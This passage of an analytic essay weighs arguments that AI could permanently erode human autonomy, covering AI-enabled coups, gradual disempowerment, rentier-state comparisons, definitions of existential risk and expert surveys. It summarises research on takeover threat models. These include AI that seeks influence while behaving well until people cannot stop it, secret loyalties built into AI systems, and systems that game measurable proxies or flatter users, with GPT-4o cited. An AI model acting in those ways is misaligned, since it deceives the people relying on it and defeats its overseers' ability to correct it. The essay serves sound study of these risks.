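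*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) describes a more complete solution to the problem of succession. A regime could write its aims into advanced AI systems, keep many copies and have them check each other for changes. The systems would not die or gradually drift from those aims, so the first leaders could impose them on everyone who came later. This would require AI that reliably kept the aims it was given, which developers cannot yet guarantee.

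AI could also help a would-be dictator take power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if machines did the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could demand that military AI obey one person. Somebody at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later relied on. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries "could enable authoritarian capture".

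Keeping power forever with AI would be much harder than taking it. The regime would have to withstand foreign rivals, quarrels among its leaders and faults in its machines. A state that no longer needed workers or taxpayers would have one less reason to compromise, but it would still face these dangers.

### What AI does not solve for a dictator

When fear keeps people quiet, a ruler can't learn what they think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma. AI might help by inferring people's opinions from what they buy, read and say in private. But people who know about the surveillance will change their behaviour as well as their words. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make the problem worse by learning from distorted data and passing the distortion on to the ruler. The findings of Waight and colleagues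 make this more plausible, since an official who asks a chatbot about public opinion may get an answer shaped by the government's own newspapers.

Rivalry between agencies is another obstacle. Ryan and colleagues suggest that combining surveillance data across departments and regions may be harder than collecting it. Agencies often have reasons to keep information to themselves, since it gives them influence. Language models are good at reconciling messy records, so they should make the data technically easier to combine, but the political problem may remain because an agency with access to all the data could become a rival to the ruler.

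Citizens can use AI too. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* describes activists who used facial recognition to identify police officers who had hidden their names during protests. One developer in Portland, Oregon, checked the city's ban on the technology and found that private use was still legal. People also learn to fool automated checks. After Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025, 85 per cent of the children in one early survey said they were still using it, and some teenagers had tricked the software that estimated their age. However, these examples come from democracies, where the penalties for evasion are mild. Activists who identify police officers can embarrass them, but they don't have the officers' power to make arrests.

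Extensive surveillance did not prevent recent uprisings in Iran and Bangladesh. Iranians organised protests across the country in January 2026, partly through social media. The government survived by killing thousands of people, imprisoning around 50,000 and shutting down almost the entire internet for 20 days, according to Vesteinsson. It evidently could not rely on prediction and quiet pressure to keep people at home. In Bangladesh, a mass uprising removed Sheikh Hasina's government in August 2024, even though it also censored its critics.

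The night before Hasina fled, Bangladesh's generals decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, according to Reuters. Despite its surveillance, the government still depended on people to carry out its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a future government might end that dependence, but this would require machines that could replace soldiers as well as analysts.

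## Why institutions might stop serving human needs

Most institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials, so both have some reason to keep people fed, healthy and educated. Premise 5 is that AI will remove this reason.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that institutions might stop serving human needs. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also by being needed. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people. Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's institutions broadly give people what they want, though not that they are just. They expect competition to change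 this, because organisations that use machines wherever machines do better will beat those that don't. People could end up with little influence even if no AI schemed, no tyrant seized power, and every manager and minister made sensible decisions.

### Wages, prices and the economy

Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, according to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues. A worker can reliably buy coffee because she earns money to pay for it and many strangers earn money by supplying it. If AI did her job more cheaply, she would lose that income, and the suppliers would lose their financial reason to serve her.

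Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI can increasingly do the other work too, so people may have less to move to. Employers could also switch to AI quickly, because they can copy an AI system, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They also don't pay a minimum wage or social security contributions for software. A company that has a human check every decision may be too slow to compete. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace soon.

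Wages might give little warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise when automation begins and collapse before it is complete.

In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, they cannot afford basic goods, because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. In an invented example, a family's income rises from $40,000 to $50,000 while the cost of its rent, food and heating rises from $20,000 to $60,000. The family is now $10,000 short each year, although substitutes for its needs, such as films, games and virtual friends, may cost it almost nothing.

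This is still a forecast. Labour's share of income has long been stable, which suggests that earlier technologies did not break the link between the economy and human work, but we can't infer from this whether AI will. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes predictions ranging from a net gain in jobs to nearly full unemployment. AI has become much more capable since then, which makes widespread replacement of workers easier to imagine, but a machine's ability to do a job doesn't show that employers are already using it to replace workers.

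### Taxes, strikes and the state

States have relied on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance made states more responsive. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. AI could replace soldiers and police, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. AI could also replace the officials who now use some discretion when they apply the law. If AI also drafted the laws, citizens might need an AI system to understand their rights.

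If a state gets 60 per cent of its revenue from labour, a strike by half the workforce cuts its revenue by 30 per cent for as long as the strike lasts. If labour supplies only 10 per cent, the same strike cuts revenue by 5 per cent. Suppose the strikers want a housing programme that would cost 8 per cent of revenue, and would stay out until they won it.

| Revenue from labour | Cost of the strike | Cheaper for the state |
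|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Build the housing |
| 30% | 15% | Build the housing |
| 16% | 8% | Either |
| 10% | 5% | Refuse |

The real difference could be larger, because a strike today also stops factories and so reduces the state's revenue from taxes on profits, whereas automated factories would keep running. But a few workers may matter far more than the average. If the remaining workers included the technicians who keep power stations running, a few thousand of them could do more damage by striking than millions of office workers can now. People would lose this kind of leverage only when almost everyone was easy to replace.

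Governments may run short of money well before they stop needing their citizens. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the 27 European Union countries, most of which tax labour more heavily than capital. Automation shifts income towards capital, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. In their main scenario, AI makes the economy 12 per cent larger. If public services grow by the 11.3 per cent that people want, the budget deficit still rises by nearly 1 per cent of GDP. Governments could expand services by only 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit.

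This squeeze is modest, and services still improve. The model assumes that everybody who loses a task to a machine finds other work, so it cannot show what mass unemployment would do. But it does show how a government could get into the habit of letting services fall behind the economy without being hostile to the people who use them.

Many governments might collect little money from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI comes from a foreign company that books its profits abroad. In the simulation, corporate tax raises almost nothing, while a levy on the company's AI revenue raises much more. Without such a levy, the country would still need its people's work and taxes but have less money to spend on them.

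### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their people's work, typically from selling oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many have done badly for ordinary citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI will have a similar effect on any state or company that earns its money from machines, because spending on schools, wages and welfare will no longer bring it a return. In the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine adds that the main worry is society having less incentive to care about people in general, rather than inequality between people.

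But oil states vary enormously in how well they serve their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries under long-serving autocrats. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept control of the money. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt were more likely to build a welfare state, as in Oman, which suggests that people can be protected because rulers fear them as well as because rulers need them.

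Norway fits the theory even less well. Its government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, close to the third that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets from mining. Yet Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The share of revenue from resources explains little by itself.

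Drago and Laine credit Norway's success to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse: An Essay Series* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine also cite, provide better evidence. They found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's established democracies.

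Norway's example is not decisive, however, because the country still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources and most of its adults have to work. No democracy has yet had to look after a population whose work it hardly needed. Drago and Laine also argue that AI would be worse than oil. Oil eventually runs out, and a state needs people to pump it and guard the wells. AI could do those jobs, and a ruler with automated weapons would have less reason to fear a revolt. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. Acting early makes sense even if the rest of the argument is doubtful, because citizens have more bargaining power now than they would if their work lost its value.

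### Culture without a human audience

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition between ideas, habits and stories. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

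An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users found it fascinating and wrote about it, and their writing entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1, built by a different company, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

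People could also lose their influence while keeping a rich culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have only marginal influence on the states they live in.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. For example, a newspaper columnist who lets AI choose her arguments might write five columns in the time a rival takes to write one. Readers would then mostly get the AI's judgement under human names. Influence could shift from people to AI in this way even if every columnist kept their job.

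Culture is nevertheless the weakest of the three cases. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that people will still pay for culture, so producers will have to please them. He adds that people will notice when a way of life is ruining their neighbours, and copy those who are doing better. This reply is persuasive as long as people have money to spend, so the cultural argument depends heavily on the economic one.

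### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can do damage as easily as it can correct failures. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. An AI company could lobby for looser rules, earn more under them, and spend the extra money on advertising that makes replacing people seem normal.

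Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI destroys most jobs and the government pays everyone a basic income, the payment meets people's material needs but makes them dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government restricts harmful AI content, it gains power over what people read. If voters get more direct control over the government, whatever has distorted their opinions will affect its decisions more. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole spiral starts with culture, because people use their values to govern everything else. But its claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results is much stronger than the research on persuasion supports.

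In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that all these feedback loops run in the same direction. The scenario leaves out people who see what is happening and fight it. They may organise, strike or elect a party that promises to stop automation, even before the technology arrives, because they expect it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

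This is a serious objection to any prediction that people will become irrelevant without a struggle, but it doesn't show that they would win. A country that held back could fall behind richer and better-armed rivals. Resistance also needs leverage. In the strike example, workers who organised while labour supplied 60 per cent of revenue would probably get their housing, but those who waited until it supplied 10 per cent probably would not.

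### When the figures improve and life gets worse

Voters would resist less if every official statistic looked good. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback, described this danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, but poorly for other goals. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap in progress between the two kinds of goal.

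Christiano uses crime as one example. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. Burglaries then rise to 1,100, but an automated police system makes reporting so tedious that only half the victims bother. Reported burglaries fall to 550, and the system appears to have cut crime by almost a third. Similarly, companies could raise profits by manipulating customers, and politicians could pass laws that only seem to solve problems.

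At first, people notice when a measure is flawed and choose a better one. As the systems grow more complicated, though, people need machines to supervise them, and those machines also pursue whatever is easy to measure. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because for a while they do get richer.

Christiano supports his account with argument rather than data. The early stage he describes has since happened on a small scale, when good test results briefly hid how much OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users. Nobody has yet seen the later stage, in which attempts to correct the problem fail.

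The essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until people can no longer stop them. By November 2026, Christiano was warning of a rapid loss of control. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Such a takeover requires AI with goals of its own, but gradual disempowerment does not. If it came that soon, institutions would have little time to drift away from human needs.

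### Votes, property and AI on people's side

A common objection, described in *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that people will still have political power because they will be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Most pensioners, for example, have stopped working and could not hurt a government by going on strike, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while the rest of the population works and expects to grow old.

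*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. A minister might sign every law but rely on AI to draft it, explain it and report on its results. Whether that is a loss depends on whom the AI serves. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to well-designed AI could be a grave mistake, because the AI might pursue people's interests more competently than they do. Truthful assistants could also warn citizens that they were losing influence and help them act together.

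That reply holds only if people want the truth. Davidson, trying to make the best case against his own view, imagines a society in which most people choose assistants that play down the danger, and companies supply them. Research on sycophancy makes this quite believable. Even a loyal assistant can protect a person only if it can do something about the threat. A poor family's AI adviser, for instance, could not lower the price of land.

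Davidson's strongest objection is that Kulveit and colleagues never explain why AI systems rather than people would end up with the wealth. He argues that even if nobody earns a wage, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and governments can tax it and share it out.

However, few people own much capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that labour is naturally spread out, because nobody can accumulate brains as they accumulate shares. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if most income came from capital and land, everyone else would find it harder to regain influence through hard work. Existing wealth may not be safe either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but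 mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

Citizens could own capital together, as Norwegians do through their national fund. At an assumed return of 3 per cent, that fund would pay each citizen about $9,000 a year, which would help but not replace a wage. A fund that owned much of a far richer, automated economy could pay more, but citizens would still depend on the state choosing to keep paying them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore looks for a way to give citizens leverage like that workers have when they can withhold their labour.

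Davidson also doubts that competition is strong enough to make everyone powerless. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and the dozens of people who run them would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control themselves. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its developers intend.

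The philosopher Adam Bales draws distinctions that show how much of premise 5 still holds given this. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) is about AI that seizes power, but its terms also fit a gradual loss of power. People are dominated when someone has illegitimate power over them. They are incapacitated when they can no longer build good lives, for example because they cannot get food, shelter or company. Humanity is disenfranchised when humans no longer influence the course of civilisation. If a hundred people owned all the machines and ran the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because some humans would still be in charge, but nearly everyone else could be both dominated and incapacitated.

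Davidson accepts that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens and that this could concentrate power. This is enough for premise 5, which is about the needs of ordinary people rather than the position of the most powerful. If the owners were generous, people would have food, homes and good hospitals, as many Omanis do. But Drago and Laine expect generosity based on fear of revolt to be unstable, because a government can return to repression once revolt is no longer a threat.

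## When lost autonomy counts as an existential catastrophe

A government that neglects its people can do terrible harm, but its successors can usually repair some of it. According to premise 6, nobody could repair the losses described so far. If so, a comfortable society whose members no longer control their own lives might count as an existential catastrophe, as human extinction does.

### What counts as existential

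In *Existential Risk* (2013), Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include outcomes in which everybody survives.

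"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold, but it usually describes something much less severe than "existential" does. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The world produces about $100 trillion a year, a thousand times that financial threshold, so humanity could recover from many catastrophes of that size.

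Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. By the same reasoning, a "permanent" loss of autonomy is one that lasts for most of the time humanity would otherwise have had. Suppose people lost control of their society for a thousand years and then regained it for a million. Strictly speaking, this would not be an existential catastrophe, but it could still be one of the worst things that ever happened, since about 130 billion people would be born during that thousand years at today's birth rate.

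An earlier paper by Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002), distinguishes "terminal" harms from "endurable" ones, which people can recover from or cope with. Its examples of terminal harm to one person include death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. Imprisonment is the closest match to lost autonomy, since a prisoner may be healthy and well fed. But the paper describes terminal harm partly as losing the potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to", which would exclude people whose aspirations had shrunk, as premise 4 predicts they will. The word "desirable" in the 2013 definition avoids this problem but reopens the dispute about whether contented dependence is bad.

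### Three kinds of lasting dystopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sorts inescapable dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants to live that way, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, most people want the life they have, although it falls far short of what they could have had. Most of the outcomes described so far fit one of these kinds:

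| Outcome, if it lasted | Kind of dystopia | Who might end it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments stop serving people because their rivals have | Undesired | Enough of them acting together |
| A ruler uses AI to watch everyone and replace soldiers | Enforced | Rebels, foreign rivals or quarrelling insiders |
| People hand every decision to a kindly AI, as in Krook's story | Desired | The people themselves, if they still wished to and knew how |
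| Huxley's world state | Enforced by the Controllers, desired by most citizens | The Controllers |

This classification raises a problem for the argument. An AI-backed dictatorship is clearly bad, but many people would have reason to fight it. It is much less clear that a society of contented dependants is bad, though hardly anyone would fight it. People could also get used to an undesired dystopia and come to desire it, which would make it harder to escape and to condemn.

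*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of getting it back. Delegating decisions is not enough, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the rules. None of the harms measured in the earlier sections comes close to this standard. For example, the students who stopped understanding their own code could learn to program again, and lonely ChatGPT users can stop using the app.

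Warnings about AI often don't address whether people could recover from the harms they describe. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists a dozen dangers, including mass manipulation, near-total intellectual dependence and the end of human culture, and calls any one of them a catastrophe for civilisation if it fully happened. It suggests asking whether very capable AI would make each danger possible, whether anyone would benefit and whether existing institutions would prevent it. These are sensible questions, but they don't cover recovery.

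### What could make the loss permanent

Lost skills are the weakest reason to expect a loss of autonomy to be permanent. A population that could not run its power stations without AI would be in danger if the AI failed, because training engineers takes years and a city has food for only a few days. But people could relearn the skills while the AI still worked, perhaps from the AI itself. Lost skills would therefore delay recovery more than prevent it, provided people wanted to recover and the AI's owners let them.

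AI could change people's values so that they no longer want their autonomy back. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) discusses "value lock-in", in which AI fixes one set of values and moral progress stops. It counts a permanent dystopian society as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Each generation normally questions some of what its parents believed. Children might do this much less if the same AI system taught all of them and its owners never updated its values. Such a system built in 1800 could have taught children for centuries that slavery was normal.

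Entrenched power could prevent people from recovering even if they wanted to, for example if a regime had AI systems that protected its aims after its founders died. In a 2012 interview, republished on a blog as *mankind is underestimating risk*, Bostrom accepts that past tyrannies were eventually overthrown, but says that technology for surveillance and for weeding out dissidents could make one permanently stable. Even without such technology, slavery outlasted individual tyrants and persisted for thousands of years before most countries abolished it. It ended partly because people in some places had rejected it while others still practised it.

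The hardest condition to meet is that no rivals remain, because a loss is existential only if it affects all of humanity. If one country kept its schools, elections and human-run businesses, people elsewhere would still have somewhere freer to envy or flee to, as in Caplan's argument about dictatorships. Anyone who calls lost autonomy an existential catastrophe must therefore explain why no country would hold out. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) suggests that competition, which also drives gradual disempowerment, might force companies, governments and armies everywhere to hand important work to AI. But people in some countries could accept being poorer to avoid this, and competition between armies does not require anyone to let an AI assistant choose their friends or their job.

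These conditions would be more dangerous together than separately. People who had lost their skills could relearn them, unless they no longer wanted to or a government stopped them. Even a government that stopped them could not easily hide the example of a freer neighbouring country. Premise 6 holds only if several of these conditions occur at once, all over the world.

### One decisive event or many small harms

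Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe has to be "a single decisive event", not several lesser ones whose damage adds up. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, none of which does much damage alone.

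Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI assistants have manipulated people for years, faked recordings have made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they are told. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

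In this story, manipulation is dangerous mainly because it destroys the trust that people need in an emergency. This is plausible, and the persuasion experiments did not measure it. But the story ends in ruin, whereas Krook's humans live comfortably. The story also needs a reason why recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19's disruption of economies everywhere. Covid-19 shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of those economies recovered.

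*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make each other much worse, and together they will amount to an existential catastrophe. One of its examples is the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's health service £92 million. The attack could have cost far more if patients had also received convincing fake messages telling them to stay away from hospitals and nobody had known which announcements to believe.

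Bales sets aside AI's benefits and argues only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. He also assumes that no single actor will dominate the world and that people will be able to keep up with the pace of change. These assumptions make the scenario easier to believe, but they also make recovery easier, since it could begin in any of many centres of power.

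Other writers give manipulation and dependence a smaller role. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, published in BMJ Global Health in 2023, Frederik Federspiel and colleagues name the control and manipulation of people as one of three ways people could misuse AI, alongside weapons and the replacement of human labour. They treat self-improving AI as the threat to humanity's existence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "enfeeblement", in which people lose skills and control as they leave more of the world's work to machines, but only as one danger among many. Enfeeblement fits the argument about autonomy better than Kasirzadeh's blackout does, because it can happen without a disaster.

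### The arithmetic of a long argument

In Krook's version, convenience replaces premises 1 and 2, which leaves five steps. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is about 3 per cent. Someone who finds every step fairly believable may still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

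This method is easy to misuse, because anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. The same story told in ten steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, would have only a 0.1 per cent chance overall. People also tend to judge each step separately and forget that the steps may have a common cause.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that governments regulate AI well. If they do, each of the five steps has a 20 per cent chance. If they don't, each has an 80 per cent chance. Any one step, considered alone, then has a 50 per cent chance, which seems to imply the 3 per cent answer. But the chance of all five is about 33 per cent under bad regulation and almost zero under good regulation, so the overall chance is about 16 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

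| Assumption about the five steps | Chance that all happen |
|---|---|
| Each has an 80% chance, given the earlier ones | 33% |
| Each has a 50% chance, given the earlier ones | 3% |
| Each has a 50% chance overall, but all depend on regulation | 16% |

People may also lose their autonomy through several routes, such as personal dependence, dictatorship or an economy that no longer needs workers. Three independent routes with a 3 per cent chance each would give a total of about 9 per cent, so blocking one route does not settle the overall risk, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes. But the routes are not fully independent, because each leads to an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent. If such losses had only a 5 per cent chance of being permanent, no number of routes could raise the total above 5 per cent. The estimate therefore depends more on permanence than on how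 well chatbots persuade people.

Common causes have the opposite effect on the chance that at least one of several disasters will happen. Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. The researchers warn against drawing such conclusions, because the same conditions could cause several catastrophes together or none.

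### Who is worried

Many AI researchers worry about manipulation and control, even though some of the evidence is weak. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they report that 79 per cent thought AI manipulation of large-scale public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These ratings of concern do not show that most researchers expected either problem to be permanent.

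Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries how likely different AI risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey had three rounds, and after each of the first two, participants saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. On average, the specialists gave the concentration of power and wealth through AI an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new protections, and about 11 per cent if they took practical, affordable measures. For false or misleading information, the chance without new protections was about 13 per cent.

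Overreliance on AI, the risk closest to Krook's argument, came 20th of 24 when specialists rated severity, but eighth when all participants chose the three risks that worried them most. This may be because the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to privacy, but not lost skill or companionship, so a society could score well on all ten even if its members forgot how to make decisions.

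These estimates may be too high. Most participants had chosen to work on AI risk, and they rated only the risks they knew about. Such specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters have. The estimates are also of little use for judging the risk of existential catastrophe, because they cover only five years and use a $100 billion threshold.

An older survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), compared the views of 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than other risks but more damaging. Voters rated AI risks in general as more likely and more damaging than experts did. The 120 experts were those who agreed to take part out of about 8,000 invited, so they may not have been typical, and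 opinions may have changed since.

The United Nations panel's July 2026 report comes closest to a joint scientific judgement. The panel's 40 members, who serve independently of governments and companies, warn that "rapid, unchecked deployment" of AI carries considerable risks, including harm to users' mental health and to social systems. They add that researchers poorly understand how individual conversations with AI lead to changes across a whole society, such as weaker social ties or less civic participation. The available studies are snapshots that do not show how the effects build up over time.

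In the argument about lost autonomy, that gap lies between the lonely or dependent user and the society that can no longer correct itself. The panel will publish its first full report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Until then, governments face a dilemma that the panel describes: if they wait for clear evidence, they may get it too late to act. The dilemma is most severe for harms that cannot be undone, which gives governments a reason to study permanence first, though it does not show that any particular harm is permanent.

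### Is "existential" the right word?

Many people hear "existential" and think of extinction. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* criticizes Bostrom for using "terminal" in an unusual sense that includes some outcomes people would survive. A writer who calls dependence on chatbots "existential" may seem to be making it sound as urgent as a much worse event.

Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, a 2023 essay, uses "existential" in the sense it has in existential philosophy. It argues that humanity will survive AI but that AI will wear down abilities and experiences people consider essential to being human, such as making judgements and coming across things by chance. The essay's claim that AI can perform only specific tasks is long out of date, but its distinction is still useful. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly separates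 existential risk from "ikigai risk", the loss of meaning, which he names after a Japanese word for a reason to live.

Bostrom was already using the broad definition of existential catastrophe in 2002, so it was not invented to make AI companions sound dangerous. But a writer who uses it has to argue that the loss of autonomy would be permanent. Showing only that many people would be lonelier and less capable establishes a great harm, but not an existential catastrophe.

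### Slow adoption and old panics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new tool. The United Nations panel gives this some support. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. If AI follows the same course, governments and voters will have years to notice what is going wrong.

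AI has become much more capable since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, but their argument is about how fast people adopt technology, so better models do not refute it. The speed at which individuals have adopted chatbots is a more serious difficulty. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Chatbots have spread among individuals far faster than electricity did because people can use them without redesigning buildings. Personal dependence could therefore come decades before institutions stop needing people. Society would then have time to prevent premise 5, but people might be less able to use that time. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as inequality and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophes that others fear.

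Fears about new media have also often been wrong. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, but radio did not ruin their lives. The psychologist Amy Orben describes a cycle in which each new technology raises the same fears, researchers start again from nothing, and the next technology arrives before they have an answer.

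This history gives good reason to distrust early claims that AI companions are addictive, but less reason to dismiss the whole argument. A radio could not answer a child's questions, flatter her or do her parents' jobs, and the fear that states and companies will stop needing people is not really about media.

### Whom the warnings serve

Some critics suspect that the AI industry benefits from talk of catastrophe. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its products as the work of geniuses, so powerful that they might destroy the world. He was responding to the alarm after Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the company and his former employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Ball complains that journalists rarely asked why insiders' predictions deserved so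 much trust.

He is criticizing warnings about extinction. The argument about lost autonomy is less flattering to companies, since people who make it accuse them of harming their customers for money. But it can still help companies, because claiming that chatbots control people's minds also advertises them to anyone who wants to buy that power. The field experiment on hidden persuasion suggests that chatbots have less of this power than those buyers would expect. Even if companies gain from a warning, it may still be true.

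*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about existential threats became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is evidence against the related complaint that warnings about the distant future draw attention away from people AI is harming now. Bengio and colleagues also reject the choice between present and future harms, because the two often have similar causes and solutions.

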